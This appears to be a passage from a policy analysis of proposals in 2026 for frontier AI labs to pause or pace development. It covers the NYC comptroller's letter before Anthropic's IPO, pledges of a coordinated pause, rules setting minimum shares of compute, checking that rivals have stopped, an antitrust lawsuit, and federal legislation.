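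Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that in October 2026 Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, asked Anthropic to delay its listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Levine's office oversees pension funds with $330 billion in assets and more than 750,000 members. 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) adds that Levine feared a catastrophic accident after the listing could sharply lower the share price. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported a second warning on 2 November, about weak shareholder rights.

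Anthropic listed on 19 November anyway. Levine had little leverage because the city's stake in the company was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. A group of large funds that refused to buy would have had more influence. After the listing, shareholders can propose resolutions, but the founders can defeat them by voting together.

It is also unclear whether delaying its listing would have made Anthropic's pledge more credible. The company would have avoided the pressure of a daily share price, but it would have lacked about $116 billion that could now pay for a pause. Altman called a listing "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*), and OpenAI postponed its own. OpenAI therefore has no public shareholders to placate, but it still needs private investors to cover a very large cash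 deficit, and they could object to a pause just as firmly.

Levine asked for a delay in selling shares, not in training models. A pension fund might do better to ask for the 12-month version of Sharma's model, published every year.

### The June and July 2026 proposals

A lab loses the most from pausing when its rivals don't, so a shared pause would reduce its losses more than any other remedy. The idea is at least three years old. *Coordinated Pausing* described a scheme in which developers would pause together when tests found dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities.

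On 4 June 2026 Anthropic came closer to offering this than any lab had before. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that if good systems for verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They list what this would take:

- Several well-funded labs, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
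- Each can check that the others have stopped.
- The agreement says what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

This pledge depends on what competitors do, and it is soft because it states an expectation rather than a promise. It differs usefully from Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, where the test is whether rivals are safe or far behind, because it is easier to establish whether a rival has stopped training than whether its models are safe.

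Clark told CNN that "all I have is a gas pedal", Quartz reports. But Favaro and Clark also write that one lab could pause immediately by itself, though they argue that this would achieve much less because it would mostly change who was in front. So the company can pause, but it doubts that pausing alone would do enough good.

On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind.

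The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down automated AI development, without asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories don't want a pause now but want to be able to have one later. The statement is good evidence that senior people at rival labs see the same problem, though it doesn't commit any of them to a date, a threshold or a sum of money.

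On 3 September, the sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on labs to set up a pacing agreement "immediately", negotiated jointly and open to third-party checks (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Nine days later, Amodei proposed that labs in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with agreements between governments as a further step. He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his proposal would not produce a pause even if it fully succeeded.

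### What a shared pause does to the bills

If its rivals paused too, Anthropic would avoid most of the $10 billion it could lose to departing customers in a year-long training pause. It would still burn about $21 billion, because its compute bill goes up whether or not anyone else is training.

A proposal from a forecasting group would let labs earn some of that back. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the group sets out several ways for the US government to slow AI development:

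- A temporary pause, during which labs use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the lab publishes. This leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- A rule that labs may use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on the risk a lab may impose, which outside assessors would estimate. One example is a chance of less than 1% a month of an existential catastrophe.

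Dylan Patel usually puts the share of compute that serves customers at 40%. If that holds for Anthropic, a 70% minimum would move another 30% of its compute to paying users. That capacity costs about $21 billion a year. At the low rate of $1.25 of revenue for each dollar of compute, it would bring in about $27 billion, more than enough to close the gap.

But the other labs would be doing the same, and so much new capacity would probably push prices down. If each dollar of compute earned half as much, Anthropic would take in about $13 billion and still be $8 billion short. The safety minimum would also cost Anthropic nearly $18 billion a year, a quarter of its compute bill, for research that brings in no revenue and that rivals can read.

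These sums suggest that an indebted lab could accept a rule on compute shares more easily than one that leaves machines idle. The rule is also easier to check, since an auditor can more easily see what a machine is running than whether a lab is being careful. The AI Futures Project admits that a lab could prepare training data before a pause began, and that staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Progress would slow during the pause, but the lab would quickly recover some of the lost progress afterwards.

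### Checking that rivals have stopped

A shared pause fails if a lab can cheat without being caught. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a lab that kept going could take the lead. They cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but add that such verification systems took decades to build.

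The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues that enforcement is a bigger obstacle than verification. Even if governments could detect cheating, it says, they would have no way to enforce a pause on a powerful country that refused, and the US and China are unlikely to open their best systems to each other's inspectors. This is a strong objection to a worldwide pause, but a weaker one to a pause among the few American labs at the frontier. The AI Futures Project says an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal.

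Verification inside the labs has advanced further. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given METR's evaluators the employee-level access that Amodei had promised a month before. According to 金融界, Altman and Musk have both supported having outside auditors at leading labs, though that is a smaller step than letting them in. Outside auditing is the only remedy for a lab's freedom to judge itself that a lab has put into practice. METR can find out whether Anthropic has stopped a training run and publish its view, but it can't order a stop, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

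### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to make less of something usually break the law. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

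Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei published a proposal on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed it the same day. These statements may not be enough, because courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, not just rivals saying similar things.

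The antitrust risk is still serious for a lab that wants to go further. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. A jointly negotiated pact of the kind the state lawmakers requested would give plaintiffs much better evidence than four public statements, and the lawmakers' request doesn't waive federal law. Amodei wants the government to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. A lab that pauses alone doesn't face this risk, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for having no plan to pause alone.

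### Whom a slowdown would serve

Many critics doubt the motives behind these proposals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a pause mechanism only days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* complains that a lab that asks others to agree on when to stop still keeps building until they agree.

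The charge about the share sale is the weakest of these. A company trying to excite investors would not normally tell them that its industry should grow more slowly. Warnings about powerful models may work as advertising, but Anthropic could have issued them without proposing the slowdown.

The charge about leadership is stronger, because a pause keeps the labs in their current order, at least for a time, and the leader gains most from that. Critics of Anthropic's wider regulatory proposals say something similar. The investor David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licenses. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, itself included (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). The rules Anthropic proposed in June would spare small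 companies, which supports his answer, but they would do less for a well-funded challenger trying to catch up.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects a different commercial motive, since spending billions racing to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, some labs might be glad to spend less on training.

Self-interest can make a pause pledge more credible, even though it counts against the proposal's fairness. A lab is more likely to keep an agreement that also protects its sales and saves it money. A pause works against the interests of labs that are behind, so an assessor should look most closely at whether those labs would stay in a shared pause.

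### Federal law

An agreement backed by federal law would address both antitrust and enforcement. The US has not gone that far. An executive order of early June 2026 directs agencies to identify which models are dangerous enough to need attention. According to the Internet Governance Project, developers can then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other partners. The scheme is voluntary and delays a release by at most a month.

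Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes that the government be able to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations. An independent evaluator would also have to review each developer's risk reports. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million of AI revenue or over $1 billion of AI research spending.

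Fines linked to revenue would fix the main flaw in the state laws, which is that a large lab can ignore the penalty. But Congress may be reluctant to impose them. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a law that slowed the labs could hurt many voters.

The power Anthropic proposed in June is also a power over deployment. A government could use it to stop a release while the company kept training the model and using it for its own research. The legal speed limit Amodei proposed in November would have to cover that internal work to make a training pause more likely.
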